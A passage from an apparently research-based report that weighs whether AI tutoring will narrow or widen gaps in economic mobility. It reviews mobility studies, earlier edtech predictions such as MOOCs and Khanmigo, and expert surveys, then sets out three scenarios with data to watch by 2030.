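The last row is implausible because a difference of 1 SD would exceed the 0.91 SD gap in math between Black and white American eighth graders in 1990. But the two rows above it are both consistent with a program that loses half its effect in the first year, and one result is five times the other. A trial that followed the same children for several years would therefore improve the forecast more than another short trial.

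A change in what employers pay for skill has a larger effect than the table shows, because it also applies to the existing skill gap. In the earlier example, where the skill gap is 0.8 SD, a fall in the earnings premium from 12% to 6% per SD shrinks the earnings gap by 4.8 percentage points, eight times the effect of the tutor in the first row.

Most of these effects would be hard to see in the usual measures of mobility. If one family has four times the income of another and the intergenerational elasticity (IGE) is 0.40, a 0.6% rise in the poorer child's relative earnings would lower the IGE to 0.396. A 6% rise would lower it to 0.36. Published estimates of the American IGE differ by far more than either of these changes.

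### How fast mobility has moved

Mobility can change quickly without any change in instruction. Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues found that the earnings gap between white Americans from high- and low-income families was 30% larger for those born in 1992 than for those born in 1978. Over the same period, the gap between white and Black Americans from low-income families shrank by 30%.

According to Opportunity Insights (2024), the research group behind the study, average income at age 27 fell by $2,000 for white children of low-income parents and rose by $1,200 for white children of high-income parents, widening the gap by $3,200. On an income of $30,000, the tutor's 0.6% gain would be $180, and the 6% gain in the more favorable ten-year case would be $1,800. Background changes like these could easily hide either gain.

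Changes in parents' employment seem to have caused the changes in children's mobility. Chetty and colleagues found that children did better where employment rose among the parents around them, and that children who moved to such places gained more if they moved younger. If AI changes how many parents have jobs, it could affect mobility within a generation, regardless of how it changes tutoring.

A different measure gives a much less alarming picture of the same era. In *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality*, Wodtke, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied occupational class among Americans born between 1945 and 1990. They estimated how likely children from each class were to end up in each of the other classes, then applied those probabilities repeatedly to simulate later generations.

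Suppose 70% of children from the upper class and 30% of other children end up in the upper class. Family origin then makes a difference of 40 percentage points for the children, 16 for the grandchildren and about 6 for the great-grandchildren.

Wodtke and colleagues found that mobility was stable overall, but fell for people from the upper and lower classes and rose for those from the middle. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where some of the researchers work, explains that growth in professional jobs moved fewer people up than before, but this was offset by more people changing class through competition for existing jobs.

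Both studies can be right, because one measures the earnings of particular groups and the other measures class across the population. A forecast that "mobility will fall" would have been right for the white children in the first study but wrong on the overall measure in the second. A useful forecast has to specify the measure, the group and the age at which researchers will check the outcome.

### How earlier predictions turned out

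Free online courses prompted similar hopes. In 2012 Sebastian Thrun, founder of the online course company Udacity, predicted that within 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. In early 2013 the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that nothing had more potential to lift people out of poverty than these courses.

Thrun's deadline is far off, but the early results were poor. In a spring 2013 pilot at San José State University, students in Udacity's courses mostly passed at lower rates than students on campus. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in 2019 that about 3% of participants in Harvard and MIT's online courses completed them in 2017–18, and that growth in participation came mainly from affluent countries.

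Predictions about AI have followed a similar course. THE Journal's *Experts Weigh in on Merits of AI in Education* (2018) reports that 63% of the 979 experts in a Pew Research Center survey that year expected AI to leave most people better off by 2030. Many expected cheaper lessons adapted to each learner, and such lessons now exist.

Sal Khan said in a 2023 TED talk that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" (Pedley-Smith, 2026, *Lessons from Khanmigo*). By April 2026 he called Khan Academy's AI tutor "a non-event" for many students, because they hardly used it.

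Khan has since objected to the conclusion that AI tutoring failed. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says that Khanmigo's first version changed learning less than he had hoped, and that students had to recognize when they needed help and know how to ask for it. He says models have become far better at math since 2022 but still don't write good lessons that match a school's curriculum. He adds that a tutor that can see and discuss a student's drawing, which he demonstrated in May 2024, is only now becoming practical.

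In each case, the predictions were right that technology would make instruction cheap and widely available, but too optimistic about how many people would use it and how much they would learn. These are only a few cases, and people tend to remember bold predictions. Khan's prediction also had no date or measure, so it could still come true. Even so, this record favors forecasts based on how students actually use a tool, which Oreopoulos and Low also recommend.

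### What experts expect now

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys from 2024, 61% of AI experts expected AI to benefit K–12 education over the next 20 years, compared with 24% of American adults. Among the experts, 68% of men and 42% of women expected a benefit. Even if AI improves education on average, most of the benefit could go to richer children.

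The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed economic forecasts. It reports a survey of 69 economists and several other groups, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, meaning that AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks. In that case, the median economist expected the richest 10% of Americans to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

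Better information about AI progress would not settle these questions. According to the survey paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

Neither survey's published results include a forecast of how closely children's incomes will follow their parents'. A forecast of inequality is a poor substitute, because the sociologist Deirdre Bloome found little relationship between inequality and mobility across American states (cited by the think tank Equitable Growth, 2024).

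### Which trial results will age

Errors and bad advice, like the suggestions that hurt weaker business owners in Kenya, are the problems in this report most likely to become rarer as models improve. Tutoring is also improving. Khan Academy (2026) tested changes to its tutor between October 2025 and April 2026 and reports an improvement of six percentage points.

A voice interface could help children who read or type slowly, although poor reading did not clearly explain why some gained less in Sierra Leone. A memory of past sessions might help more, because the tutor could return to topics a student had never mastered.

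The effect of tutors that take more initiative is harder to forecast. Oreopoulos and Low list initiative among the features that might get students to engage, and students in the British trial by Google and Eedi did well when the platform started the conversation. But opening Khanmigo's chat window automatically made no detectable difference. Working through a mistake with a student is a bigger change than opening a chat window, so results from earlier versions may understate what a more active tutor can do.

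Motivation will probably change more slowly. Better models can make practice with an AI tutor less frustrating, but they also make homework easier to avoid. So the losses in the Turkish and Chinese studies may persist with newer models unless schools change how they set and check homework.

Supervision depends on staff, timetables and parents' working hours, which a new AI model doesn't change. A better AI tutor also won't create entry-level jobs, and better AI may remove some.

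### Three scenarios

In the **little effect** scenario, AI tutors improve, but most students use them briefly and schools supervise this use about as much as they do now. Some poorer students catch up a little while others outsource their homework, and the differences mostly fade. The earnings gap changes by less than 1%, and mobility depends on other things, such as parents' employment. This scenario is the natural starting point, given past experience with education technology.

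**For the gap to narrow**, schools would have to provide regular supervised sessions, with more hours in poorer areas, and students would have to build on each year's gains. Selecting students by test score alone would not be enough. In the earlier example, sessions that raised every low scorer by 0.08 SD narrowed the gap by family income by only 0.016 SD. Repeated for ten years, with half of each year's gain lasting, that comes to 0.08 SD, or about 1% of earnings. To narrow the gap by 6% of earnings, poorer children would have to gain 0.10 SD more than richer children each year. Employers would also have to keep hiring beginners and paying for the skills they had learned.

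In the scenario where the gap widens, richer children practice under the supervision of parents, tutors or well-staffed schools, while more of the poorer children let AI do their work. Companies also cut the entry-level jobs they advertise but keep filling others through referrals. In the earlier example of 100 first jobs, such cuts left poorer young people with 77% of their previous jobs and richer ones with 82%. Poorer young people therefore lost about 6% relative to richer ones, which is as large as the gain from ten years of tutoring in the favorable case. The lasting loss of income would be smaller, because most of those who missed out on these jobs would find other work.

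These scenarios can also combine, with skills becoming more equal while first jobs become less so. By 2030, three kinds of data should help distinguish the scenarios. The thresholds for test scores are rough judgments.

| Evidence by 2030 | Little effect | Narrower gap | Wider gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in unassisted test scores by family income | Changes by less than 0.05 SD | Shrinks by 0.10 SD or more as poorer students improve | Grows by 0.10 SD or more |
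| Supervised hours of practice | Low in most schools | Higher in poorer schools | Higher in private and affluent schools |
| Entry-level hiring by parents' income | Changes equally for both groups | Poorer young people gain ground | Poorer young people lose ground |

Test scores have to come from supervised exams without AI, such as NAEP, because homework marks can rise while students learn less. How the gap changes over time matters as well as its size. Suppose one group gains 0.10 SD more than another each year. If half of what remains of each year's extra gain fades every year, the gap is about 0.09 SD after four years and hardly larger after ten. If half of each year's extra gain is permanent, the gap is 0.20 SD after four years and keeps growing.

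Comparing districts that introduced supervised sessions in different years would be more convincing than using national scores, which can't show whether AI caused the change. Average eighth-grade math scores in the United States fell by 0.2 SD between 2019 and 2022, which is larger than most of the effects in question.

Forecasters should take hours of practice from session records, because the number of licenses a school buys is a poor measure of use. These records could also identify early which students are likely to struggle. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* describes research that used students' first few hours on a program to help predict their test results months later. Such a prediction doesn't show that the program helped the students who did well.

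To compare hiring by family income, researchers would have to link young workers' employment records to their parents' tax records. People who turn 22 in 2030 were about 14 when ChatGPT appeared, so they had little or no AI tutoring as young children. If the employment gap between 22-year-olds from richer and poorer families widens by then, changes in the job market will be a more likely cause than unequal AI tutoring in primary school.
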